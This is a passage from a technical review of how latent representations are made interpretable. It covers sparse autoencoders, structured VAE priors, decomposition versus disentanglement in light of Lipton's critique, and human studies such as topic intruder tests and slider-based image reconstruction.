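They tested these assumptions on artificial clusters, each representing a concept. One measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's examples that it detects. When a flat boundary could isolate a concept, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect 1. When no flat boundary could, they never scored above 0.5, the score of a feature that detects every example of a concept but also responds to twice as many examples of other concepts. SpaDE scored 1 in both cases.

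Another dataset had clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more features for more complex clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues built these datasets to violate particular assumptions, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in language models. SpaDE also had the most specific features in an image model, but it can divide one concept into several. The experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be both positive and in the past tense. Hindupur and colleagues compare their conclusion to that of Locatello and colleagues, since both found that a method succeeds only if its biases suit the data.

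*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends this argument to concepts whose values form a curve or surface. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A method that treats concepts as directions can represent the circle with a fixed group of three features that together span its plane, and none of them has to correspond to a day. A method that treats concepts as points can place a landmark at each of the seven days and reconstruct other positions as weighted averages of the landmarks. These reconstructions must lie within the shape the landmarks enclose, so halfway between two neighbouring days they fall about 10% short of the circle. A group of features may thus capture a concept even if no single feature does, and a test that looks for one feature per concept would miss this.

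### Do sparse features isolate known concepts?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on sentences with known properties. They generated 382,459 training sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

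Most features were informative about only one concept, so they scored highly on disentanglement in Eastwood and Williams' sense. But completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing others. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they found the feature most correlated with it, set that feature to five times its maximum value in training, and measured the effect on all the concepts. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended value divided by the total effect on the values of other concepts. The table shows mean selectivity when two of the concept values had a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation in the training data:

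| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between inputs | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about half as large as the intended one. Some individual features had much higher selectivity, up to 1.29.

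The last kind of autoencoder in the table learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. Its features tracked the true concepts equally well no matter how strongly the concepts were correlated in training, as the theory behind it predicts. But its selectivity was low, so a feature can track a concept reliably and still be a poor way to control it.

The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the features' separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

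The experiment covered only four concepts in artificially generated sentences. The main test changed only one feature per concept, although each concept was spread over about ten. The feature that best detects a concept may also not be the one that best controls it. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised classifiers for detecting concepts known in advance. These classifiers tracked the concepts substantially better than sparse autoencoders unless the correlation in the training data was above 0.9.

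## Does a structured prior produce the structure it describes?

A structured prior often produces only part of the structure it describes. In Mathieu and colleagues' sparsity experiment, a sparse prior had much less effect without the α term, which penalizes a mismatch between the aggregate encoding and the prior. Two years later, Miao and colleagues called changing the prior surprisingly ineffective and gave two reasons. The prior affects training only through a penalty that competes with reconstruction, and the usual Gaussian encoder may be unable to fit the prior's shape.

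### How strong is the penalty?

The settings of the sparsity experiment show how weak the pressure from a prior can be. If one dimension has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for some image, using it rather than leaving it unused adds 2.3 nats to the loss under a standard normal prior. Under the sparse prior it adds 3.8 nats, only 1.5 more. Each image had 1,024 pixels, and an error of 0.1 in a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, added 1 nat. Using the dimension therefore lowers the total loss, even under the sparse prior, if it reduces the average error per pixel by 0.0004. Many dimensions can achieve that reduction, which is enough under either prior.

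A standard normal prior doesn't guarantee normally distributed codes either. Kalinin analyses a simplified VAE with two equally common images, each with its own Gaussian encoding in one dimension. At the best solution, the aggregate encoding has the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1, but it can still consist of two clusters. If the encodings have means of −0.9 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, the density at 0 is only about a quarter of the density at either mean, whereas the prior is densest at 0. In this model, the clusters merge only when β times the assumed variance of the pixel noise reaches the square of half the distance between the images. Below that level, keeping the clusters apart improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

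*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) points out that unless training reaches a perfect solution, the loss only sets an upper limit on the mismatch. If the loss is 20 nats above its theoretical minimum, the mismatch can be anything from 0 to 20 nats, so the loss can fall without the match improving.

### When the encoder has the wrong shape

A sparse prior in two dimensions looks like a cross, because most codes lie near one axis or the other. The encoder's noise should be wide horizontally and narrow vertically for an image on the horizontal arm, and the reverse for one on the vertical arm. At the centre the noise should be cross-shaped, which no Gaussian is. The encoder has to learn both where to put each image and how the noise should change with position. When Miao and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE with a sparse prior on two-dimensional sparse data, neither the individual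 encodings nor their aggregate matched the cross.

The poor fit adds a penalty even for a dimension that carries no information. The Gaussian closest to the prior from the sparsity experiment diverges from it by about 0.09 nats per dimension, or 4.5 nats over 50 dimensions. With a standard normal prior, the penalty would be zero.

Narrow encodings can fit a complicated prior more closely, because many small Gaussians can together approximate almost any shape, but they also overlap less. If every encoding had a standard deviation of 0.5, the density of the aggregate at zero could not exceed 0.80 in any dimension, while the sparse prior has a density of 1.51 there. A smaller standard deviation would allow a taller peak but reduce overlap. The two conditions for decomposition can therefore conflict when the encoder is Gaussian.

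An unsuitable encoder can also harm the generative model. *Joint-stochastic-approximation Autoencoders with Application to Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) shows this with 100 artificial data points, each with three values generated from two latent factors. The generative model belonged to the same family as the process that generated the data, so in principle it could have fitted them perfectly. The VAE still failed to learn the data distribution, because its diagonal encoder could not represent the exact distribution of codes for each point. The paper's method treats the encoder's samples as proposals and accepts or rejects them according to the model, which compensates for the encoder's errors.

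### Measuring the mismatch in small batches

The α term is meant to correct a mismatch directly, but first a program has to measure it. Calculating KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) requires the density of the aggregate encoding at each sampled code, which is an average over the encodings of all n images in the dataset. Training normally uses a small batch of images at a time. For a code z sampled from image x, a common estimate is

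q(z) ≈ (1/n) q(z|x) + ((n − 1)/n) × average of q(z|x′) over the other images x′ in the batch.

This estimate of the density is correct on average. The divergence, however, depends on the logarithm of the density, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Two randomly chosen images seldom have overlapping encodings, so the batch average is nearly zero most of the time and very large on rare occasions. Mathieu and colleagues show that the rare occasions contribute little after taking logarithms. What remains is

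estimated mismatch ≈ average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ln n.

Since ln n is a constant, it has no effect on training. The other term is the penalty that the β-VAE already uses. With small batches, raising α therefore has almost the same effect as raising β.

Suppose that a model of 2D Shapes matches its prior perfectly and that its codes carry 10 nats of information about the images. The true mismatch is 0. The estimate subtracts ln 737,280, which is 13.5, from the average divergence of the individual encodings, which is 10 nats. The result is about −3.5, although a divergence can't be negative. If the overlap is spread evenly, about 33 images share each region of the latent space. The chance that a batch of 64 includes another image from the same region as a given code is roughly 0.3%, and a batch of about 16,000 would be needed to raise that chance to 50%. The penalty still pushes the model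 to discard information, even though there is no mismatch to correct.

Mathieu and colleagues avoided this problem in the pinwheel experiment by using all 400 data points at every step. In the sparsity experiment, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't have this bias. But it was so noisy, even with very large batches, that they matched only each dimension's marginal distribution. They also tried training a second network to distinguish codes from samples of the prior, but found this unstable.

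*LeWorldModel* (2026), a more recent paper on a predictive model trained from pixels, projects the model's representations onto many random lines and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. If the projections match in every direction, the full distributions match too. This method can detect errors that are missed when each dimension is checked separately. For example, if all dimensions were on for the same fifth of the images and off for the rest, any two would both be off in 80% of codes, compared with 64% under the sparse prior, so the distribution of their sum would differ from the prior's.

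The isotropic Gaussian is a convenient target because its projection is the same in every direction. A sparse or clustered prior would need a different target for each direction. Mathieu and colleagues also expected the sliced Wasserstein distance, another measure based on projections, to be biased in small batches.

### Building the structure into a mapping

Miao and colleagues' alternative, the InteL-VAE, keeps the standard normal prior and the Gaussian encoder but adds a second set of codes. It works as follows:

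1. The encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over intermediate codes, y.
2. The training objective compares this distribution with a standard normal prior, as in an ordinary VAE.
3. The program samples y and passes it through a mapping g, which produces the representation z = g(y).
4. The decoder reconstructs the image from z.

To generate a new image, the program draws y from the standard normal distribution, applies the same mapping, g, and decodes the result. Every code passes through g in both training and generation, so the designer can impose a structure without specifying its density. The mapping also reshapes the encoder's noise to suit the structure. Miao and colleagues prove that the divergence between an encoding and the prior can't increase when both pass through g, and stays the same if g is invertible.

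The mapping can be fixed. To make two clusters in one dimension, Miao and colleagues' formula moves each code away from zero by 5 times the fifth root of its distance from zero. A code at 0.01 moves to 2.0 and a code at 1 moves to 6, while a code at exactly 0 stays there. Less than 1% of codes drawn from the prior end up between −2 and 2, which leaves a wide gap between the clusters even though the mapping is continuous. For data arranged in a ring, another fixed mapping divides each two-dimensional code by its length, which puts almost every code on a circle.

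Sparsity requires a learned mapping, since the designer doesn't know which dimensions each image needs. A small network takes y as input and multiplies each dimension by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). An additional penalty encourages each image to use few dimensions and different images to use different ones. It is the average entropy of the individual selections minus the entropy of the average selection. Entropy is high if a selection is spread over many dimensions. With four dimensions, the penalty reaches its minimum of −1.39 if each quarter of the images uses a different single dimension. It is 0 if every image uses all four dimensions or if every image uses the same one.

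The penalty doesn't produce sparsity by itself. When Miao and colleagues added it to an ordinary VAE trained on handwritten digits, the Hoyer sparsity score rose only from 0.230 to 0.235, and the generated images became much worse.

In the InteL-VAE, g can also be seen as the first layer of the decoder, and z as a partly decoded version of y. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about priors that transform Gaussian noise with a learned invertible function. Such a model defines the same joint distribution as one with a Gaussian prior and a different decoder. An ordinary decoder that is flexible enough could therefore generate the same images. The mapping makes some solutions easier to learn, and it determines which layer the user reads as the representation.

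### Does the mapping work better?

Miao and colleagues compared image quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They trained each method ten times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also trained models with a single code dimension on only the 0s and 1s, and counted how many generated images a separate classifier identified with less than 80% confidence.

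| Method | FID, all digits | Ambiguous images, 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 42.0 | 2.5% |
| Fixed mixture prior | 41.2 | 4.5% |
| GMVAE (learned mixture prior) | 41.0 | 3.5% |
| VampPrior (prior built from encoder outputs) | 38.8 | 2.4% |
| Normalizing-flow encoder | 35.0 | 16.2% |
| InteL-VAE | 32.2 | 0.9% |

The fixed mixture prior improved the FID by only 0.8, with a standard deviation of 3.3 between runs. On the simpler dataset, it produced more ambiguous digits than an ordinary VAE, even though a clustered prior is meant to separate the groups. The InteL-VAE did better on both tests, but its digits were still ambiguous more often than the real images, of which 0.2% were ambiguous.

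One reason may be that the mapping fixes the gap in z but doesn't ensure that the intermediate codes follow their own prior. Kalinin's analysis applies to y as much as to the codes of an ordinary VAE. If the encodings of y form clusters that don't line up with the mapping's boundaries, generation will still use codes that were rare in training. Miao and colleagues also let the model learn the sizes of the two clusters. When 40% of the digits were 0s, the learned share averaged 36%, but with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs.

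The sparsity experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. An ordinary VAE had a Hoyer sparsity score of 0.22, about what random Gaussian codes would get, so its codes showed essentially no sparsity. Its FID was 68.6. With a strong sparsity penalty, the InteL-VAE scored 0.46 with an FID of 68.0, so its codes were much sparser at similar image quality. With a weaker penalty, its sparsity score was only 0.25, but its FID improved to 64.9.

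Variational sparse coding, the spike-and-slab model of Tonolini and colleagues, reached only 0.28 and had an FID of 337. This comparison may be unfair because the original code failed during training on CelebA, so Miao and colleagues used another group's version, which barely increased sparsity even on simpler images. The CelebA comparison also leaves out Mathieu and colleagues' method. On Fashion-MNIST, where Miao and colleagues included it, it increased sparsity modestly and made the generated images considerably worse.

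A mapping can also impose a hierarchy by computing each group of dimensions from the group above it and some new noise. On CelebA, linear classifiers trained on 50 examples of such codes predicted 40 labelled attributes with an average accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 79.1% for codes from the best ordinary VAE. With 10,000 examples, the accuracies were almost equal, at 85.7% and 85.5%.

None of these figures measures whether people understand the codes. FID compares images, the Hoyer score measures how unevenly values are spread across a code, and a linear classifier can use a combination of dimensions that no person could interpret. Miao and colleagues show individual dimensions that change the gap between trouser legs, the length of a coat or the style of a shoe, but these are selected examples. A direct test would be to have people predict what happens when a dimension changes, and compare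 their accuracy for sparse and ordinary codes.

### Fitting the prior to the codes

Changing the prior instead of the codes can also reduce a mismatch. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) shows that if the encoder and decoder stay fixed, the best possible prior is the aggregate encoding. The VampPrior approximates this during training. *VAMP-Diff* (2026) applies the VampPrior to optical recordings of the pulse and describes it as the average of the encoder's distributions for K artificial inputs, which the model learns together with its other parameters.

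Fitting the prior to the encoder's codes can improve generation, because new codes then come from regions where the decoder was trained. But it doesn't impose a structure chosen in advance. On CelebA, the VampPrior described the codes more accurately but left them dense. It lowered the FID from 68.6 to 67.5, and sparsity stayed at 0.22.

Some models keep the prior fixed and train the aggregate encoding to match it, without penalizing individual encodings. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) considers such models with a deterministic encoder, which gives each image a single code. These models avoid the conflict between matching the prior and keeping each encoding informative. But their encoders add no noise, so they lack the overlap between encodings that encourages a VAE to place similar images near one another.

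### Discrete codes

A model can also guarantee separate groups by allowing only a limited number of codes. The vector-quantized VAE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. No value can fall between two entries, so the model needs no penalty to keep the groups apart. As with a mixture prior, this doesn't ensure that an entry corresponds to a category a person would recognise.

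Other systems keep a continuous latent space and divide it into numbered regions afterwards. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) points out two ways to assign the numbers, either by where the encoder puts the data or by which typical output the decoded result most resembles. The two may disagree, and how much they disagree can change when the model generates new data.

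In Kalinin's two-cluster example, suppose the encoder's regions meet at 0 and the decoder's meet at 0.3. The two methods then give different labels to any code between these points. This interval contains only about 4% of encoded data but 12% of codes drawn from the standard normal prior. Good reconstructions would not reveal the problem, because the decoder uses the continuous code, not its discrete label. A mismatch between the prior and the aggregate encoding can therefore make discrete labels less reliable too.

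### Splitting the signal itself

Designers can also impose structure before the data reach the encoder. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) do this for speech in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*. They use "decomposition" in the signal-processing sense of splitting a recording into components, such as frequency bands, that add up to the original. Mathieu and colleagues use the term differently.

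Their model, the DecVAE, passes the original recording and each component through the same encoder and gives each its own group of code dimensions. It has no decoder, so it can't reconstruct or generate sound. One term in its training objective pushes the internal representations of different components apart, and another pulls each of them towards the representation of the original. The two terms can't both reach their ideal values, and the best compromise makes the original's representation an even mixture of the component representations. A further term, weighted by β, pulls the codes of each component towards a standard normal prior.

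When Ziogas and colleagues removed the prior term by setting β to 0, the model still produced disentangled codes. On TIMIT, a collection of read speech, disentanglement scores changed little across β = 0, 0.1 and 1. On a set of emotional recordings, the version without the prior scored 0.237 on Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement metric, compared with 0.168 for a version with β = 0.1 that split the signal in the same way. Raising β above 1 made the components less distinct, because the prior pulls them all towards the same distribution.

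This is good evidence that a model can learn structured codes without a prior. It is weaker evidence against structured priors, because the DecVAE's prior was an ordinary Gaussian with no particular structure. A model without a decoder also doesn't need a prior for generating data, and generating data was one of Mathieu and colleagues' main reasons for putting structure in the prior.

The DecVAE's advantage over other models is harder to judge. On simulated vowels it scored up to 0.58 for disentanglement, compared with 0.06 for a β-VAE. But its codes had 192 dimensions and the β-VAE's had 48, and Ziogas and colleagues found that this score rises with the number of dimensions even for random codes.

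Splitting the signal works best when the factors occupy different frequency bands. In the simulated vowels, the two lower frequency peaks depended mainly on the vowel and the highest one on the speaker. Removing the codes for the highest component reduced the score for identifying speakers by 0.12, but the score for identifying vowels by only 0.02. Ziogas and colleagues also built a dataset whose two factors, a time delay and the overall loudness, each affected the whole spectrum. They tried splitting these signals into two to six components, and each time both factors were spread across all the components.

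## Does Lipton's critique support the move from disentanglement to decomposition?

Lipton's critique supports asking designers to state which structure they want in a latent space. It gives no reason to prefer clusters or sparsity to independence, and its doubts apply equally to all three until someone shows that these structures help people.

### How the decomposition paper cites Lipton

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues first made the connection in a 2018 workshop paper, *Disentangling Disentanglement*. They wrote that researchers often seek disentangled representations because they want interpretability. They meant interpretability in the sense of Lipton's decomposability, which they applied to latent representations that "admit intuitive explanations". The introduction to the full 2019 paper repeats the citation. The paper's conclusion cites Lipton again for the word "decomposition",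 and calls overlap and the match to the prior "the two factors of decomposability".

The workshop paper also makes the move from disentanglement to decomposition explicit. Mathieu and colleagues argue that the aim of decomposability "places no a priori constraints on the form of the decompositions", so long as the model captures them effectively. Independence is then just one option. Lipton doesn't require the parts of a model to be independent either, but he does require each part to have an intuitive explanation, which the two conditions leave out.

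The introduction cites section 3.2.1 of Lipton's paper for decomposability, but in the current version, from 2017, that section covers text explanations, and decomposability is in section 3.1.2. The number doesn't fit the original 2016 version either, because its section 3.2 has no numbered subsections. This is probably a slip, since both versions define decomposability in almost the same words.

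Lipton comes closest to discussing latent spaces in section 3.2.1, where he describes a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that represents users and products by latent factors. Training ties each factor to a topic in the product reviews, and the system then uses the most common words in the matching topics to explain why a product suits a user. Lipton leaves open what the factors mean, noting that other researchers have questioned interpreting a topic by its top words.

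### Decomposability and decomposition compared

The two concepts differ in what they describe and in how someone would check them:

| | Decomposability | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Every input, parameter and calculation in a model | The encodings of the data, individually and on average |
| What it requires | An intuitive explanation for each part | Suitable overlap and a match to the chosen prior |
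| How to check it | Find out whether people understand each part | Compare probability distributions |

An ordinary VAE can't be decomposable in the literal sense, because nobody can explain every weight in its encoder and decoder intuitively. Mathieu and colleagues apply the term only to the latent representation, which is a weaker requirement but can still matter in practice. Suppose a hospital uses a VAE to compress each scan into ten numbers, then trains a linear model to predict a diagnosis from them. Lipton's definition excludes models with anonymous inputs, so the linear model can't be decomposable unless someone can say what the ten numbers mean.

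Mathieu and colleagues argue that unsuitable overlap impedes interpretability however well the codes match the prior. At most, this makes their conditions necessary for interpretability. A latent space can meet both conditions and still have dimensions that are hard to explain, as in an example adapted from *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021). The images show a simple room, and a two-dimensional code represents the colours of the wall and the floor. Suppose that each colour varies along a scale from red to blue and that the two are independent standard normal variables.

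1. The encoder multiplies each colour value by √0.9 to get the means of an image's encoding, and adds noise with a variance of 0.1 in each dimension.
2. The means have a variance of 0.9 across the dataset. Adding the noise gives 1, so the aggregate encoding matches a standard normal prior exactly.
3. Now rotate every encoding by 45 degrees, and let the decoder reverse the rotation. The prior stays the same, and so does the overlap between any two encodings.

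If the original latent space was decomposed, the rotated one is too. But a one-unit step along either new dimension moves both of the original dimensions by 0.71, so the wall and floor change colour together. A reader might still describe one dimension as "both surfaces become bluer". With eight properties instead of two, a rotation can mix them all equally, so a one-unit step along any new dimension moves every original dimension by 0.35, some up and some down. Most people would not find any explanation of such a dimension intuitive.

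A structured prior doesn't rule out this kind of problem. Suppose a model of handwritten digits has well-separated circular clusters, and within each cluster one dimension tracks slant and the other tracks thickness. If we rotate the codes in one cluster by 90 degrees about its centre, the cluster keeps its shape, so the codes still match the prior, and the overlap within each cluster doesn't change. But the dimension that tracks slant in the other clusters now tracks thickness in this one.

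Conversely, a code can be easy to explain without being decomposed. The obvious code for cows and camels is easy to understand, but its two numbers are correlated, so it doesn't match an independent prior.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that interpretability has to be a separate goal from independence. They build into their model two guesses about what makes a dimension easier for people to understand: it always affects the same area of an image, and the change it makes is visually simple. To measure simplicity, they move along a dimension in small steps, use an image-recognition network to measure how different each image looks from the last, and add up the differences. In the room example, the total is lowest when each dimension controls a single colour.

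They compared this measure with Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement score on 1,800 trained models. The rank correlation was 0.44 across all the models, but 0.72 among those that used more than four dimensions. Models that leave out some of the factors can look misleadingly simple. The measure is still a proxy for human judgement, but unlike decomposition's two conditions, it rests on an assumption about readers.

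### What the critique supports

Lipton's critique best supports decomposition through his rule that any claim about interpretability should "fix a specific definition". Researchers who called disentangled codes interpretable often broke this rule by switching between the two senses of disentanglement. Decomposition requires designers to choose a structure and write it into the prior, so others can check whether the codes have that structure and dispute whether the choice was sensible.

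This is a good reason to be explicit, but a narrow definition can be just as explicit as a broad one. A researcher who defines disentanglement by an exact measure, such as total correlation or Eastwood and Williams' score, and reports the result has done what Lipton asks. The case for allowing other structures depends on the problems with independence, such as correlated factors, which are separate from Lipton's critique.

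Lipton's suggestions for future work offer more direct support. He thinks richer training objectives could reduce the gap between what a model optimises and what people want from it, and he gives "sparsity-inducing regularizers" as an example. A sparse prior is such a regularizer. Lipton therefore seems open to building structure into training, though he was writing about supervised models. But a richer objective reduces the gap only if it includes something people want, and Lipton doesn't say that people always want sparsity.

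The case against treating decomposition as an answer to Lipton is that his complaint also applies to each new structure. He objected to researchers who declare their models interpretable "axiomatically, absent further argument", and calling a model sparse or clustered instead of disentangled doesn't supply that argument. Mathieu and colleagues' claim to have produced clusters and sparsity largely meets Lipton's standard because they defined both structures and examined the codes for them. They also say that the sparse dimensions capture meaningful features of clothes, but their evidence is their own interpretation of four dimensions.

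The framework's breadth adds to the difficulty. Two designers could choose different structures for the same data, both for the sake of interpretability, and neither condition would show which choice was better.

A stated purpose could settle which kind of structure to look for. A biologist counting the types of cell in a tissue sample has a reason to want clusters, while someone who wants to change a person's hair in a photograph without changing the face has a reason to want separate dimensions. Lipton advises those who use post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show that the method achieves it, and this advice suits latent structures too. Without a purpose, decomposition is still a useful way to describe and test structure, but it isn't evidence of interpretability.

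### Where each structure fits in Lipton's account

Independence, sparsity and clustering correspond to different ideas in Lipton's account, so evidence that one of them helps readers wouldn't show that the others do.

Independence can make a model easier to explain one part at a time. In the invented population used earlier to illustrate Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination changed sign when the model included age, because older people were much more likely to get vaccinated. Suppose instead that half of each age group gets vaccinated, and that the risks stay the same:

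| Group | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Younger people | 10 of 500 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The weight is now −6 points whether or not the model includes age. In general, if the inputs of a linear model are uncorrelated, adding or removing one doesn't change the weights of the others. A linear model trained on independent code dimensions would therefore avoid part of the fragility that Lipton described. Moving to a prior with dependent dimensions gives up this advantage, so his example, if anything, supports independence.

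The advantage is limited because factors that the code leaves out can still distort the weights, and the inputs may be harder to name. In the cow and camel example, the independent code replaces the background with a variable for whether the background is typical of the animal. This makes the weights more stable but one input less intuitive, and decomposability requires an explanation for both inputs and weights.

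Sparsity is closer to simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's calculations. Lipton connects simulatability with the common claim that sparse linear models, such as those produced by the lasso, are more interpretable than dense ones. The lasso is a regression method that sets many weights to zero. If it keeps five features out of 1,000, a reader can ignore the other 995 for every prediction. In a sparse latent space, however, each data point uses its own selection of dimensions. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the prior turned on about ten of the 50 dimensions for each image. A reader would need to know what about ten dimensions mean to describe one image, but what all 50 mean to describe the whole dataset.

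In this respect, sparse codes resemble the large decision trees that Lipton discusses, in which each prediction takes only a few steps. But a person can follow those steps by hand, which nobody can do with the neural network that turns a sparse code into an image.

Clusters mostly support post-hoc explanation. Lipton says that deep networks have an advantage for some post-hoc explanations because they learn representations that people can visualise, put into words or use for clustering. He is referring to clustering done after training, whereas a mixture prior builds the clusters in during training. Either way, people learn what a cluster means by looking at its members, which is close to what Lipton calls explanation by example. This can be useful without explaining any single dimension.

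### Does Lipton think people impose structure?

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classifies machine-learning papers by their unstated views about the structures in neural networks. Structural realism holds that science discovers structures that exist in nature, while structural idealism holds that people impose structures on their experience to organise it and make predictions. Culcu classifies Lipton's paper as structural idealism. If that is right, Lipton would have a philosophical reason to agree with Mathieu and colleagues that the choice of structure is subjective.

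The evidence for this reading is weak. Culcu relies on two quotations. The first, about how image and language networks form representations, doesn't appear in the 2016, 2017 or 2018 version of Lipton's paper. The second rewords Lipton's point that people want interpretations when a model's training objective doesn't match their real goals. That point is about why people ask for interpretations, so someone could accept it and still believe that networks discover structures that exist in the world. Lipton also hopes that interpretations will suggest hypotheses about nature for scientists to test, which fits realism at least as well.

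Culcu's study is also small, covering five papers. Three were classified as structural idealism and none as structural realism. Culcu acknowledges that one person made all the classifications and chose the papers partly because they were technically accessible.

Culcu's criteria give a mixed result for the decomposition paper. Culcu treats an emphasis on priors and design choices as a sign that researchers impose structure, and testing against a known truth as a sign that they discover it. Mathieu and colleagues do both, since they let designers choose the prior but score their 2D Shapes models by how well the dimensions match the true factors.

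### Topic models and the intruder test

We need experiments to tell whether a latent structure helps people, and one of the best-known is older than the VAE. Topic models represent each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), which Lipton cites on interpreting topics by their top words, Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed people the most probable words from a topic along with one word that didn't belong. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to find, as "apple" would be in a list of animals.

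The correlated topic model has a prior that lets topics depend on one another. It generally did better than the simpler models at predicting new text, the usual statistical measure of quality, but its topics did worst when people judged them. This is close to a human test of replacing near-independence with a richer structure, and the richer structure did worse. It is only indirect evidence about VAEs, because people judged lists of words, not the dimensions of a code. But it shows that a prior can fit the data better and still produce something that people understand less well.

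### Rebuilding images with sliders

For models that generate images, the most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021). In their test, a person sees two images that the same model has generated from different codes, and tries to make one match the other by moving a slider for each code dimension. The image updates immediately. On the artificial datasets, the attempt succeeds when the two images agree by at least 90%. The person may give up after 30 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people to succeed more often, and faster, if they understood what the sliders did.

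They used two artificial datasets, dSprites and Sinelines. Each curve in Sinelines combines a straight line with a sine wave. Both datasets have five true factors. For each dataset they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose five dimensions were the true factors. They recruited 90 people online, of whom 30 used the sliders, 15 on each dataset. Each person tried all three models.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
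|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Targets matched | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| dSprites | Eastwood and Williams' score | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines | Targets matched | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Sinelines | Eastwood and Williams' score | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

People did best with the true factors and worst with the plain autoencoder. That difference remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE results fell in between but were less certain. Even with the true factors, people failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets, so a perfect disentanglement score didn't make the task easy.

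The two VAEs had the same disentanglement score, but people experienced them differently. On Sinelines, they rated the VAE about as easy as the true factors, at 4.1 compared with 4.0 on a scale where 7 is hardest. On dSprites, their ratings for the VAE were closer to those for the plain autoencoder. Interviews suggest that the difference came from what each dimension controlled. The Sinelines VAE had separate dimensions for the line's slope and height, and one participant quickly identified both. In the dSprites VAE, two dimensions moved the shape diagonally, which confused another participant. A rotated code can therefore be harder for people to understand than an unrotated one with the same overlap and aggregate encoding.

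### Why the choice of human test matters

The other 60 people did a simpler task. They saw an image and used a display of example images for one hidden dimension to guess whether its value was low, medium or high. This task didn't clearly separate the models. In one version on Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors.

Ross and colleagues found two main reasons. People could often pick the answer by matching images visually, without working out what the dimension meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still images. For example, a rotation just above 0 degrees looks almost the same as one just below 360 degrees, although the first counts as low and the second as high.

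A study with human participants can therefore give a misleading answer too. The simpler task avoids the mistake Lipton criticised, just asking people which explanation they prefer, because each question has a right answer. But people could find that answer without understanding the model. The slider task makes this harder, although they can still succeed by trial and error. Participants who didn't understand a model said they moved one slider after another while watching the agreement score.

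### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then ran the slider task on MNIST, where nobody knows the true factors. They assigned 105 people to seven models, 15 to each. Each person tried to match seven targets, with a lower threshold of 75% agreement.

| Model | Continuous dimensions | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
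| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| VAE with total correlation penalty | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| The same, with digit labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| The same penalty, with digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

The penalty on total correlation seems to have helped. People matched 62% of the targets with it and 40% with an ordinary VAE. With only 15 people per model, this difference is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference is evidence for the older goal, disentanglement, and not for the structures that Mathieu and colleagues wanted to add.

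The figures probably understate the differences between the models, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't match at least one target. They kept 88% of the people who tried the ten-dimensional model with labels, but only 42% of those who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder, so the exclusions removed many more failures from the harder model.

The models with labels also had buttons for choosing the digit, which is the closest the study came to testing clusters. In a separate study, ten people described their thinking as they worked, and all of them commented on being able to choose the digit. With the buttons, they also named the remaining sliders more consistently, using names such as "thickness" and "rotate". Without the buttons, some sliders got names such as "3-5-6", because moving them turned one digit into another.

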